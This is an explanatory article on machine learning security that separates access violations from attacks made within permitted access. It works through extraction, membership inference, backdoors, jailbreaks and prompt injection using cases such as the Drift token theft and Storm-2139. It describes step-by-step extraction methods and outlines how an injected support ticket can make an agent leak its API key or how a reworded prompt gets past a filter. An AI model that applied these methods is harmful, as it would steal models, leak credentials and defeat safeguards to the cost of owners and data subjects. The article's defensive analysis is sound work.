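# Access violations and attacks within permitted access in machine learning security

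## Background: permissions and attacks on learned models

Machine learning security is the study of how people attack systems built on machine learning and how the owners can defend them. The central part of such a system is a model, a program that gets its behaviour from example data instead of from rules a programmer wrote. Models run on ordinary computers behind ordinary logins, so the familiar ways of breaking into a computer work against them too. They also have weaknesses of their own, which an attacker can often exploit with only a customer account.

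Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes criminals who use stolen credentials to run large language models on other people's accounts. Often the credential is an API key, a secret string that a program sends with each request to identify the account to bill. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that in one incident attackers made more than 500,000 calls to language models in under eight hours. In another, a reseller shifted almost $1 million in model costs onto a victim company while selling customers unlimited access for about $60 a month. Some of the credentials came from public code repositories on GitHub.

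Compare a case from 2016, in which nobody stole a key. Florian Tramèr and colleagues took on a model on BigML, a service that hosts prediction models. The model sorted people into good and bad credit risks. The researchers sent it 1,150 queries and within ten minutes had rebuilt it from the answers, as Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues recount in *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (2019). They needed no special privileges. A credit model of that period is a small target, but large ones leak as well: according to *From Models to Services* (2026), Carlini and colleagues recovered one layer of OpenAI's production language models through the public interface for less than $20. (One layer is a long way from a whole model.)

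The owner loses something in both cases, but the attacks differ in whether they violate the access policy, the stated rules on who may perform which operation on which resource. The policy gave the key thief no access, so using the stolen key was an access violation, in which an attacker bypasses, breaks or deceives the check to obtain access the policy does not grant them. Tramèr and colleagues sent only queries that any user could send, so theirs was an attack within permitted access.

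### Authentication, authorisation and the access matrix

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines what that party may do. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) defines "authorize" as granting a principal (roughly, a person or program that can hold permissions) access to certain information. The textbook chapter *Access Control Fundamentals* uses the same verb for deciding on each request as it arrives. Both uses are common, but they refer to different steps. An owner authorises a customer once, and the system then authorises that customer's requests thousands of times.

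In *Protection*, Lampson (1971) imagined a system in which authentication could not fail. Programs communicate only by messages, and the system stamps each message with the sender's number. If program 6389 sends the numbers 31, 45 and 9, the receiver gets 6389, 31, 45, 9, and the sender cannot alter the first number. Lampson adds that, unlike a password, this number can be known to anyone, because knowing it does not help another program pose as 6389.

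A service treats anyone who holds an account's API key as the account holder. In the LLMJacking cases, the authorisation check may well have run exactly as designed, but on a false identity. Whether a request passed the check is therefore a poor test of whether an attacker had permission.

Lampson's lasting contribution was the access matrix. Take a set of subjects S (users and programs; Lampson calls them "domains"), a set of objects O (the things to protect) and a set of rights R, such as read and write. The matrix has a row for each subject and a column for each object, and the cell A[s, o] holds the rights that subject s has over object o. A request is a triple (s, o, r), and the system grants it exactly when r is in A[s, o]. A company that sells access to a model might have a matrix like this:

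| Subject | Prediction service | Training pipeline | Weights file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer with an account | query | none | none |
| Engineer | query | retrain | read |
| Serving program | none | none | read |
| Anyone else | none | none | none |

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them has the model. Customers may query the model but may not read its weights. Lampson described this kind of arrangement in 1971, in which a buyer could use a program "which he can only call, but not read". His example was a compiler whose owner charged by the number of statements compiled. A compiler's output reveals fairly little of its source code, but a learned model's answers can reveal a good deal more about the model, as the BigML case shows. The matrix records that a customer may query the model but has no entry for what the customer may learn by doing so.

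The serving program's row includes permissions its callers lack, because to answer a customer, the program has to read a file the customer may not read. This is usually harmless and intended. Such a program becomes a confused deputy when someone leads it to use its permissions for a party that lacks them. The danger grows with agents, systems in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as email, files or a browser. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) represents agents' permissions with a graph in which user A may reach A's calendar but not B's. The paper describes this as traditional access control adapted to agents. The agent also appears in the graph, with its own permissions.

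### The reference monitor

An access matrix records permissions, but a mechanism has to enforce them. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force, named this mechanism the reference monitor. The monitor compares every reference to a program, device or piece of data with the list of what the requester may do. Anderson required the monitor to be tamper-proof, to run on every reference, and to be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

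Those requirements were hard to meet. On one Honeywell mainframe of the time, the hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran without that confinement, even when it ran on a user's behalf. The operating system itself could not meet the requirements as the monitor, because with its supporting software it contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to check. Anderson also left some matters outside the monitor's scope, including user authentication. The monitor relies on something else having already authenticated every user, and a stolen key defeats that step.

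The central threat in Anderson's fifty-year-old study is a malicious user who has legitimate access to the system. This user looks for a flaw that will let them obtain files the access matrix denies them, so the attack is an access violation by an account holder rather than an attack within permitted access.

A perfect monitor would allow all 1,150 BigML queries. Each request is (customer, prediction service, query), and the cell for that customer and service contains "query". Nobody asks to read the weights file, so the monitor never consults the cell that contains "none". *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) similarly observes that such attacks consist of many individually plausible queries, so any suspicious signal builds up only over a run of them. If the researchers violated anything, it was the intended policy, which is what the owner wants the system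 to do or withhold, whether or not any check enforces it.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security practitioners sort harms into violations of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Siva Kumar and colleagues define these terms for machine learning systems. Confidentiality means that only authorised parties can access the system's data, algorithm and model, integrity means that only authorised parties can modify the system, and availability means that authorised parties can reach it. Lampson had listed much the same harms from the victim's point of view: someone reads or copies your data without permission, destroys or changes it, or uses up all the disk space.

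All of these definitions depend on the word "authorised", which causes problems for learned models. *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (Calo, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) mentions work by three of its co-authors that fooled an image classifier, of the kind a driverless car might use, into classifying a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Nobody modified the classifier, so its integrity is intact under a literal reading of the definition, though Siva Kumar and colleagues do class such attacks as attacks on integrity.

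A better-fitting definition appears in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It defines an integrity violation as an attack that forces a system "to misperform against its intended objectives". This definition describes harm relative to the intended policy, without reference to permissions. The taxonomy also uses "privacy" where older taxonomies use "confidentiality", to cover leaks about the model as well as leaks of its training data. For models that generate text or images, it adds a misuse category for attacks that get around a developer's limits on harmful uses.

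### Why a learned model differs from written rules

Suppose a bank writes a lending rule by hand that refuses anyone whose debts exceed three times their income. A reviewer can use the rule to work out the right answer for any application and report a bug if the program's output differs. With a learned credit model, the reviewer has no such written rule to check decisions against.

Calo and colleagues describe machine learning in two stages. In training, an algorithm uses data to produce a model for some objective, such as detecting fraud. In inference, the model makes predictions about data it has not seen. In deep learning, the method behind most current systems, the model consists of many layers of arithmetic. The training algorithm repeatedly measures how far the final output is from the desired one and adjusts the layers to bring it closer. The developer picks the data and the objective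 but does not list which output every possible input should produce, which would be impossible for inputs such as street photographs.

Developers test models, usually on examples they held back from training, but a test covers only the examples in it. Calo and colleagues describe a model that sees only blue flowers in both training and testing. It may learn to call blue objects flowers, and it will still score well on the test. The owner believes the model detects flowers, but anyone who discovers that it detects blue can get the answer "flower" by holding up something blue.

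No access check will catch this, because the check would need a list of wrong answers, and no such list exists. Vassilev and colleagues point out that the widely used learning algorithms have no security proofs like those for parts of modern cryptography, and that most defences are used because they seem to work in practice. Anderson's third requirement is that a reference monitor be small enough to test completely, which is possible because it only looks up a cell. A language model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests also performs a check of sorts, but no one can test it on every possible request, so its refusals fall well short of that requirement.

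### The attacks by name

Stolen credentials and software exploits work on a model's servers much as they do on any others. The following attacks target the model, its data or the way it handles text.

- Evasion alters an input so that a trained model gives the wrong answer.
- Poisoning supplies training data that changes what the model learns.
- A backdoor makes a model misbehave when its input contains a pattern the attacker chose.
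- Model extraction, also known as model stealing, reconstructs a model, or a close copy, from its answers to queries.
- Membership inference works out from a model's answers whether a given record was in its training data.
- Model inversion uses a model's answers to recover private features of the training data, such as a recognisable face.
- Reprogramming uses crafted inputs to make a model do a job its owner never built it for.
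- An energy-latency attack sends inputs that cost the model unusual amounts of time or power to process.
- A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse.
- Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions, and it is indirect when the text sits in content the model reads, such as an email or web page.
- A supply-chain attack tampers with a model, or with software it depends on, before the owner puts it to use.

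A small amount of malicious data can greatly change a model's output. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment on a dataset for predicting doses of the blood thinner warfarin, in which malicious samples at a rate of 8% changed the dose by about 75% for half the patients.

Prompt injection is the hardest of these to define, because the same words can be an attack or a legitimate instruction. Siu and colleagues give the example of an instruction to delete a file. The agent should obey if the instruction comes from the user and suits the task, but if it comes from a web page the agent read, obeying it may destroy the user's data. They criticise earlier definitions that count any instruction inside an email or document as an injection, because the user may have meant the agent to follow it.

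### Black-box and white-box access

Attackers also differ in how much they know about the system. NIST defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of it, including its training data and the model's architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system and may only be able to send queries and read the answers. A gray-box attacker falls in between, for instance knowing the architecture but not the weights. Siva Kumar and colleagues define white-box more broadly, requiring only knowledge of the algorithm or access to the model's source code, so the same attacker can be gray-box in one paper and white-box in another.

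How much of a model an attacker can see doesn't determine whether they had permission to access it. A developer who publishes a model's weights lets everyone examine its workings closely, and a person who studies them to find weaknesses violates no access rule. A criminal with a stolen API key may see only the model's answers, which is black-box access, but has committed an access violation even before sending a query.

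An attacker who can query a model but not inspect it can also gain something close to the ability to inspect it. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) describes how Papernot and colleagues trained a substitute for an image classifier on the classifier's answers to their queries. They could inspect the substitute freely, and they used it to craft altered images that would also fool the original.

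## Deciding whether an attack breaks a permission

In their 2019 taxonomy, Siva Kumar and colleagues listed eleven ways to attack a machine learning system in a table and recorded whether each one violates the "traditional technological notion of access/authorization". This was an early attempt to separate access violations from attacks within permitted access. Several of their answers are wrong or depend on facts the table leaves out, and working out why leads to a better test for telling the two apart.

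The question came partly from legal work. Four of the five authors had already written about computer crime together in *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues, 2018), which examined how American law would treat attacks from the research literature. Much of the main US hacking statute depends on whether somebody accessed or damaged a computer without authorisation. An attacker who alters a model while a victim is downloading it easily fits that description. Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016, was a harder case. It learned partly from its conversations, so hostile users could spoil how it talked to everyone else, even though each of them was entitled to talk to it. Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues asked, "When in principle do innocuous inputs become malicious?" but offered no answer.

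The 2019 authors also tried out an early version of the taxonomy on teams at Microsoft, 23 outside partners, standards organisations and governments. Developers and lawyers kept translating the new attacks into ones they already knew, such as data exfiltration (copying data out of a system). The authors therefore pointed out the differences throughout the paper, including in the access column. Microsoft soon used the taxonomy to add threat models for machine learning to its development process, and Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) organised the company's guide to triaging machine learning security reports around the same list of attacks.

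### The eleven answers

| Attack | Violates access or authorisation? | The authors' reason |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation (evasion) | No | The attacker prepares the altered input offline, then submits it as any user would |
| Poisoning | No | The attacker needs only to be a user, and sends bad data where others send good |
| Model inversion | No | Crafted queries, no special privileges |
| Membership inference | No | Crafted queries, no special privileges |
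| Model stealing (extraction) | No | Crafted queries, no special privileges |
| Reprogramming | No | Crafted queries, no special privileges |
| Adversarial example in the physical world | No | As for the attacks above |
| Malicious provider recovers training data | Yes | A trusted party misuses its access, though under some contracts there may be no access problem |
| Supply-chain attack | Yes | A trusted party misuses its access; planting code in a shared repository seems a technical violation, if perhaps not a legal one |
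| Backdoor | Yes | A trusted party misuses its access, though much may depend on its contract with the client |
| Exploiting software dependencies | Yes | A trusted party misuses its access |

The reason for all seven Noes is that the attacker sends requests through the same channel as a legitimate user and needs no extra privileges. This holds even for the reprogramming entry, in which researchers made a classifier of everyday images count squares instead. They imagined spammers using a photo service's classifier to solve the picture puzzles that keep bots from opening accounts. To the service, this would look like a customer submitting pictures.

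The summary gives unqualified answers, but the detailed entries are more tentative. For most of the "No" answers, the authors write that "it feels like the attacker is not misusing the system".

### Problems with the table

That phrase also shows that the summary column is about whether an attack violates access or authorisation, while the matching column in the detailed entries is about whether it misuses the system. This difference hardly matters for the No answers, but every Yes rests on the claim that a trusted party is misusing its access. A party can only misuse access it has, so at face value that claim is a reason to answer No.

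The authors' remarks about contracts suggest that they partly recognized this. A company that trains models for clients may have a contract that lets it query the finished model without limit. If it reconstructs the client's data from the model's outputs, it has done what an outside customer does in a model inversion attack, which the table marks "No".

Poisoning is marked No and a backdoor is marked Yes, though both corrupt training. The reason given for the No fits Tay, because anyone with a Twitter account could contribute to its training. It doesn't fit the warfarin experiment well, because that used a medical dataset, and members of the public cannot usually add records to one. The backdoor entry assumes a contractor who already runs the training and has no need to break into anything. If anything, the warfarin case should be a Yes and the backdoor case a No.

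In *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020), on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Adam Shostack, who wrote a book on threat modelling, raised a related objection to the evasion entry. In the entry's first example, an attacker adds noise to an X-ray so that a normal scan is classified as abnormal. Shostack sketched the system this implies and noticed that the attacker has to put the altered scan back, which requires permission to write to the hospital's image store. He suggested that the entry's authors draw the system they had in mind or define "misuse" and "traditional notions".

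Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) point out in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* that permissions are often all or nothing, so someone who can write to a file can change it in any way they like. This makes the example odder still, because an attacker who could write to the image store could swap in another patient's scan and would have little reason to bother with subtle noise. But the attack does not always break a permission. A clinic that is entitled to submit images to an insurer's model can add the noise to its own scans before submitting them. The attack is called evasion in both settings, so the name does not settle whether the attacker broke a permission.

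The table's answer for software exploits, Yes, is correct, but its reason is wrong. In its example, an adversary sends an image recognition system a corrupt input that triggers a bug in one of its software libraries, such as a buffer overflow, in which input spills past the memory reserved for it and overwrites other memory. The sender need not be a trusted party. The answer is Yes because the input changes memory that the sender has no right to change. From outside, this can look exactly like evasion, since in both cases a user submits a picture and gets a wrong label back. In an evasion attack, though, the software runs as written and the model misclassifies the picture.

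The last inconsistency concerns confidentiality, which is defined by who is authorised. Siva Kumar and colleagues class model inversion, membership inference and model stealing as attacks on confidentiality, but also say that none of the three violates authorisation. These claims contradict each other if "authorised" has the same meaning in both. The attacks can still cause harm. In one inversion experiment, researchers used a person's name and access to the model to reconstruct the person's face well enough for online workers to pick them out of a line-up with 95% accuracy.

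An attack can be both permitted and a violation because two policies apply. The access policy authorises the attacker to query the model, but the intended policy is that nobody should learn what the people in the training data look like. Spring and colleagues use a definition of vulnerability that covers both policies, since it includes anything that allows someone to violate an "explicit or implicit security policy".

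### A test in three questions

None of these papers contains the test below, though several supply parts of it. The test applies to one step of an attack at a time.

1. Did the attacker gain a right that the access policy does not grant them? If so, the step is an access violation.
2. If not, did a program use a right of its own to do something for the attacker that the attacker may not do? If so, the program is a confused deputy.
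3. If not, every right in use was the attacker's own. Did the step break an intended policy? If so, it is an attack within permitted access. Otherwise it is ordinary use.

Rights here belong to people and programs, so a thief who logs in with a stolen key has gained one.

Applying the test requires knowing the access policy. For example, *SudoBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents respect permissions, includes confused-deputy pairs in which two users make the same request but only one has the required permission. The agent should act for that user and refuse the other. Both users are trusted sources, so an agent that treats trust as permission will also act for the user without permission.

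Siu and colleagues formally define the confused-deputy condition as one in which the user has no right to the target resource, but the agent does and accesses it for the user. In their example, an employee who is not allowed to open the personnel database asks an agent with administrative rights to "show me all employee salaries". The attacker here is the agent's own logged-in user. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), the attacker is an outsider who "controls content, not code" and might write a support ticket or a web page, hoping that an agent with a payment key will read it and redirect a payout. The test gives the same answer in both cases because the employee and the outsider each lack a right that the agent has. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) summarizes the situation as "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." It lists the theft of an agent's credentials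 as a separate threat, which is consistent with treating that theft as an access violation.

An ordinary query to a model service is not a confused-deputy attack, even though the serving program reads weights that the customer is not allowed to read. The customer asks only for an answer, which the policy allows.

Suppose a customer asks a company's chatbot about a confidential contract. If the chatbot looks up the contract in a document store that the customer isn't allowed to read, and repeats what it finds, it is a confused deputy. If the model instead recites the contract from its training data, no program has used a right to the document store, so this is an attack within permitted access. Both may be equally bad for the company, but a check on the document store can prevent only the lookup.

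### Poisoned data and planted backdoors

Whether poisoning breaks a permission depends on the access the attacker had. Tay's users had a right to send it messages, so their attack was within permitted access. In an example from Microsoft, an attacker gets into the storage account that holds a face recognition system's training images and alters them to disguise certain people. If the attacker had no right to be in the account, both the entry and the alterations are access violations. A worker whose job is to label those images, and who mislabels some on purpose, is attacking within permitted access.

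A contractor who plants a backdoor is in much the same position as the dishonest labeller. In the 2019 taxonomy's scenario, a company outsources the training of a street-sign classifier and gets back a model that does well on ordinary tests but reads a stop sign as a speed limit sign whenever the sign carries a particular sticker. The contractor was permitted to choose the training data, run the training and deliver the weights, and the attack required no other permission. The test therefore gives "attack within permitted access", whereas the table has Yes. The contractor has very likely broken the contract, but a perfect reference monitor would have allowed every operation.

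The answer would change if the contractor logged back in after the handover and replaced the weights file, or bypassed a restriction to an approved dataset. Either would be an access violation. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) describes a comparable insider in multi-agent systems. The attack requires only a configuration change that whoever assembles the agents' context can already make.

Triggering the backdoor is a separate step. If the trigger is a sticker on a stop sign, anyone can place it without any rights on the classifier's computers, although doing so may well be vandalism. If the backdoor is instead in a model that runs an email agent, and the trigger is a phrase, whoever sends the phrase could get the agent to use its permissions for them. The agent would then be a confused deputy.

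Supply-chain attacks vary in the same way. The 2019 summary describes an attacker who compromises a model while somebody is downloading it, and the detailed entry is about tampering with models in a public collection. Altering another person's download or files is an access violation, but somebody who uploads their own malicious model from their own account uses only the right to upload. In the public collection, researchers found one model whose checksum, a short value computed from a file's contents, did not match the value its authors had published, which suggests tampering. Another 22 models had no published checksum.

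### The theft of the Drift tokens

Drift is Salesloft's AI chat agent for sales teams. Many companies keep their sales and customer records in Salesforce, and Drift customers connected the two with OAuth tokens, credentials that let one program act inside another without a password. In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report that an attacker used stolen Drift tokens to export large volumes of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. The thefts began as early as 8 August 2025 and continued until at least 18 August. Larsen told CyberScoop that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

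The attacker had been in Salesloft's GitHub account months earlier, between March and June, according to the company's statement, which SecurityWeek (2025) quotes. The attacker then got into Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took the tokens. When CyberScoop covered the statement, Salesloft had not explained how the attacker got into either one.

Inside Salesforce, the attacker ran ordinary database queries, such as counting a company's accounts or listing its active users with their phone numbers. Larsen and colleagues do not attribute this to a flaw in Salesforce's core platform. They judge that the attacker mainly wanted more credentials, because the attacker searched the stolen records for passwords and cloud access keys. Any that worked would have allowed further access violations.

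The theft of Drift's tokens was an access violation, because the attacker used them to pose as Drift and gain rights that customers had granted only to Drift. It was not a confused-deputy attack, even though the attacker used Drift's permissions, because Drift did nothing on the attacker's behalf. In *Prompt Injection Hacking*, a law firm's alert to clients, Bush and Gray also distinguish the theft from prompt injection, on the grounds that the attacker did not manipulate Drift's underlying model.

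Suppose someone had instead tricked the chat agent into running the same queries and reporting the results. Salesforce could have received identical requests with identical tokens, but the agent would have been a confused deputy, as Microsoft's Copilot assistant was in the EchoLeak attack, when a malicious email got it to leak files. The remedy would also be different. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August, which shuts out a thief but would not stop strangers from tricking the agent again as soon as it had new tokens.

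### Stolen keys followed by jailbreaks

Storm-2139 is Microsoft's name for a network that sold access to AI services, including the company's own Azure OpenAI Service. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the network's members into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them; and users, who generated prohibited pictures, often sexual images of celebrities. Much of the technical detail comes from Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), which names four defendants and makes allegations that the company would have to prove in court.

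Microsoft noticed in late July 2024 that somebody was using customers' API keys to generate prohibited content, and found that the keys were stolen. In its public announcement, Microsoft described credentials that the defendants had scraped from public sources, but in its legal complaint it said it did not know exactly how they had obtained all of the keys. The defendants used a program called de3u to send image requests through a relay server, which passed them to Microsoft with the stolen keys attached. Only authenticated customers may use the service, so all of this was an access violation.

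Producing the prohibited pictures also required getting past Microsoft's safeguards. Its filters check prompts and results for sexual, violent, hateful and self-harm content, and another safeguard rewrites prompts to make them safer. The complaint alleges that de3u tried to prevent the rewriting. De3u also reported when the service had rejected a prompt, which helped the defendants work out how to get past the filters.

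The defendants had no right to send prompts, so every prompt they sent was an access violation, whatever it contained. If a paying customer reworded a prompt until the filter missed it, the customer would be using only the right to send prompts, so getting past the filter would be an attack within permitted access. Microsoft's code of conduct forbids the resulting pictures, but that rule restricts what customers make with the service and doesn't affect their right to send prompts. The rule is therefore part of the intended policy. Whether breaking it could also count as unlawful access is a question for hacking law.

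The answer is different if the customer turns the filter off, because Microsoft gives full control over filtering only to approved customers. Anyone else who took that control would be exceeding their permissions.

The two steps also occur separately. According to Microsoft, three of the unnamed defendants gained unlawful access but did not appear to generate anything that broke the terms of use. Better content filters would not have stopped them. A customer with a valid key can also jailbreak the model without stealing anything, and tighter control of keys would not prevent that.

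A confused deputy can be part of the same incident. *Delegation Without Trust* describes an attacker who extracts a credential from an agent and then uses it elsewhere. Suppose the credential is an API key for a language model, and the attacker gets it by hiding an instruction in a support ticket that the agent reads:

| Step | Right that makes it work | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|
| The hidden instruction leads the agent to send out its API key | The agent's right to read the key | Confused deputy |
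| The attacker sends requests with the key from another computer | The agent's right to query the model, which the attacker has taken | Access violation |
| The attacker rewords a forbidden request until the model complies | The right to query, which any paying customer has | Attack within permitted access, if a customer did it |

If the owner revokes the key, the attacker's requests stop working, but the agent will still give its next key to anyone who writes a similar ticket, and the model will still comply with the reworded request from a paying customer.

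## Limiting attacks made of permitted queries and inputs

Database researchers encountered attacks within permitted access decades before anyone sold queries to a learned model. Suppose a company lets its analysts query salary totals but not individual salaries. An analyst asks for the engineers' total and learns that the ten of them earn 500,000. The analyst then asks for the male engineers' total and learns that the nine of them earn 440,000. The access policy allows both queries because each asks for a group's total, but together they reveal that the one woman on the team earns 60,000.

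Refusing totals over very small groups almost never works as a defence, because an attacker can pad a small group with other people and subtract them afterwards. Dorothy Denning, Peter Denning and Mayer Schwartz showed this in *The Tracker* (1979). In their terms, the nine men are a tracker, and a minimum group size of five would not block either query.

The company could instead refuse any query that overlaps heavily with an earlier one, but then it would have to store every query, and two analysts could ask one each and combine the answers. It could limit the number of queries, but two are enough for this attack. It could also make the answers less precise, but that makes them less useful to honest analysts. Owners of learned models have much the same options.

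Permission checks do not prevent attacks made of permitted queries, because they control who may query a model without limiting what its answers reveal. In *Warning Signs*, Stalla-Bourdillon, Leong and colleagues (2019) point out that older approaches to data protection assumed harm began with unauthorised access. Machine learning adds informational harms, in which a model's outputs leak information, and behavioural harms, in which somebody manipulates what the model does. Both can occur without direct access to the underlying data or code.

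### Extracting a model from its answers

The salary attack works by subtracting one equation from another. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, copied models in a similar way. Their simplest target was logistic regression, a common method for yes-or-no predictions. The model multiplies each feature of the input by a weight, adds a constant, and squeezes the result into a probability. With features x₁ and x₂, weights w₁ and w₂, and constant β, the probability of "yes" is

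p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + β))

Anyone who sees p can undo the squeezing, because ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + β. Each answer gives one linear equation, and there are three unknowns, so three queries are enough:

| Query (x₁, x₂) | Answer p | ln(p / (1 − p)) | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.269 | −1 | β = −1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | w₁ + β = 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.119 | −2 | w₂ + β = −2 |

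So β = −1, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1, and the attacker has the whole model, apart from small rounding errors.

Copying a two-class logistic model with d features takes d + 1 queries, regardless of how much data the owner used to train it. The models that Tramèr and colleagues tested took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than ten cents on Google's service at the time.

Neural networks are harder to copy because the attacker can't solve their equations directly and has to fit a copy to the model's answers. For a small network with 2,225 unknown parameters, 11,125 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original on 99.96% of test inputs. The researchers had trained the target models in their own accounts, as stand-ins for a victim's models.

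Copying a model can also reduce the number of queries that other attacks need. One earlier model inversion attack needed about 20,600 queries to reconstruct a single face from a face recognition model, or about 800,000 for all 40 people in its training data. Tramèr and colleagues used 41,216 queries to copy the model, then reconstructed all 40 faces from the copy on their own computers, where the owner could not count or refuse queries.

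### Query limits and coarser answers

Query limits work best against attacks that need many queries. A limit of 1,000 a day would not slow the copying of a two-class logistic model. It would stretch the neural network attack to 12 days and the reconstruction of one face to three weeks, which gives the owner some time to notice. The limit would also hinder the heaviest legitimate users, such as an insurer that has to score 50,000 applications overnight. An attacker can also wait or open more accounts, and with 12 accounts the neural network attack would take only a day.

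Coarser answers make each query less informative. If the service in the worked example rounds its probabilities to one decimal place, the attacker sees 0.3, 0.5 and 0.1, and the same calculation gives β ≈ −0.85, w₁ ≈ 0.85 and w₂ ≈ −1.35. This copy is poor, but more queries will improve it.

The service could go further and return only "yes" or "no". The attacker can then search for the point where the answer flips. Each query halves the remaining range, so about ten queries locate a point to within a thousandth of the original range. When x₂ is 0, the answer flips at x₁ = 1, and when x₂ is 1, it flips at x₁ = 2. Those two points determine the line where the model's answer changes. The attacker never learns how steeply the probability rises on either side of the line but can reproduce every answer.

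In experiments by Tramèr and colleagues, attacks on services that returned only labels still produced copies of several kinds of model that matched the original on more than 99% of inputs. But these attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries as attacks on services that also returned probabilities, so coarser answers make a query limit much more effective. How much customers lose when probabilities are withheld depends on what they use them for. A bank that sends every application near 50% to a human reviewer could no longer identify those applications.

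### Membership inference and the differential privacy bound

Membership inference extracts much less than a whole model, but it can still do serious harm. If a hospital trains a model only on the records of patients with a certain disease, anyone who can tell that a neighbour's record was in the training data learns the neighbour's diagnosis.

The attack works because models are often more confident about records they trained on than about similar records they have not seen. The attacker submits the neighbour's details and guesses "member" if the model's confidence exceeds a threshold. To choose the threshold, the attacker can train similar models on other data and compare their confidence on records inside and outside their training sets.

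A permission check cannot distinguish an attack from the same queries made for a good purpose. For example, Stalla-Bourdillon and colleagues describe a technique from Cornell researchers that helps members of the public find out whether a model's developer used their data.

Such an attack is usually described by its true positive rate, the share of members it correctly identifies, and its false positive rate, the share of non-members it wrongly calls members. If 100 of 10,000 people are in the training data, an attack with a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 20% flags 60 members and 1,980 non-members, so only about 3% of the people it flags are members. An attack with rates of 10% and 0.01% flags only ten members and about one non-member. This second attack is much worse for the ten members it finds, because about 91% of the people it flags are members and the attacker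 can be far more confident about each one.

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, limits all attacks of this kind at once. It is a property of a procedure that involves randomness, such as a noisy total or a training run. Take any two datasets that differ by one person's record, and any set S of possible outputs. The procedure is differentially private if

P(output in S, with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(output in S, without it) + δ

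and the same holds with the two datasets swapped. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure. Now let S be all the outputs that would make the attacker guess "member". The probability on the left is then the true positive rate, and the one on the right is the false positive rate:

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

This holds whatever method the attacker uses and whatever else they know about the person. With δ = 0.00001, the bound gives these maximum true positive rates:

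| ε | If the false positive rate is 1% | If the false positive rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.27% |
| 3 | 20% | 2.0% |
| 5 | no limit | 15% |
| 8 | no limit | no limit |

"No limit" means that the right-hand side exceeds 100%. An owner who advertises differential privacy without giving ε has therefore promised very little.

Repeated queries weaken the guarantee. In the payroll example, if nobody earns more than 100,000, a standard method adds random noise with an average size of 100,000 / ε. At ε = 1, that hides one salary of 60,000, but it also makes a total of 500,000 of little use, because the noise averages 20% of the total. For 10,000 staff with a total of 500 million, the same noise is only 0.02%. If the database draws fresh noise each time, an attacker can ask the same question 100 times and average the answers, which removes about nine-tenths of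 the noise.

In the simplest accounting, the epsilons add up. Ten answers at ε = 0.1 together provide the protection of ε = 1, and fifty provide that of ε = 5. More careful accounting shows that the total grows more slowly over long series of queries, but it still grows, so the database eventually has to stop answering. The budget also has to cover all users together, since two analysts can pool their answers.

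### Private training

The owner of a learned model can use the privacy budget once, during training. The usual method limits how much any single record can change the model at each training step and adds noise to the step. Customers can then send unlimited queries without weakening the privacy guarantee, although retraining on the same records uses more of the budget.

The main drawback is lower accuracy. Accuracy tends to drop most for rare cases, because noise that hides one patient also hides a pattern that only a few patients show. Training also takes more computing power.

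Private training protects individual records but does not keep the model itself secret, so extraction works as before. It protects a secret poorly if the secret appears in hundreds of documents, because the guarantee covers one record at a time. It also does not limit what a model can infer about people who were never in its training data. Stalla-Bourdillon and colleagues give the example of a model that detects anxiety and depression from children's voices, which could reveal these conditions in any child who speaks near a microphone.

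### Evasion by many small changes

A spam filter might compute a score from 1,000 features of a message, each with a weight of 0.01, and block the message if the score is above 0. A spammer whose message scores 0.6 could lower every feature by 0.1. This lowers the score by 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 1.0, to −0.4, and the message gets through. Each feature changes only slightly, so a rule that checks each one for unusual values would probably miss the change.

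Ordinary testing can miss this weakness too. If a tester moves each feature up or down by 0.1 at random, the changes mostly cancel out, so the score typically shifts by only about 0.03. The spammer can shift it about 30 times as far with changes of the same size by making them all push the score in the same direction. Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that deep networks are vulnerable for much the same reason, since they behave almost linearly and an image has many thousands of features. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite an audio example, in which researchers made a nearly identical copy of a speech recording that a model transcribed as completely different text.

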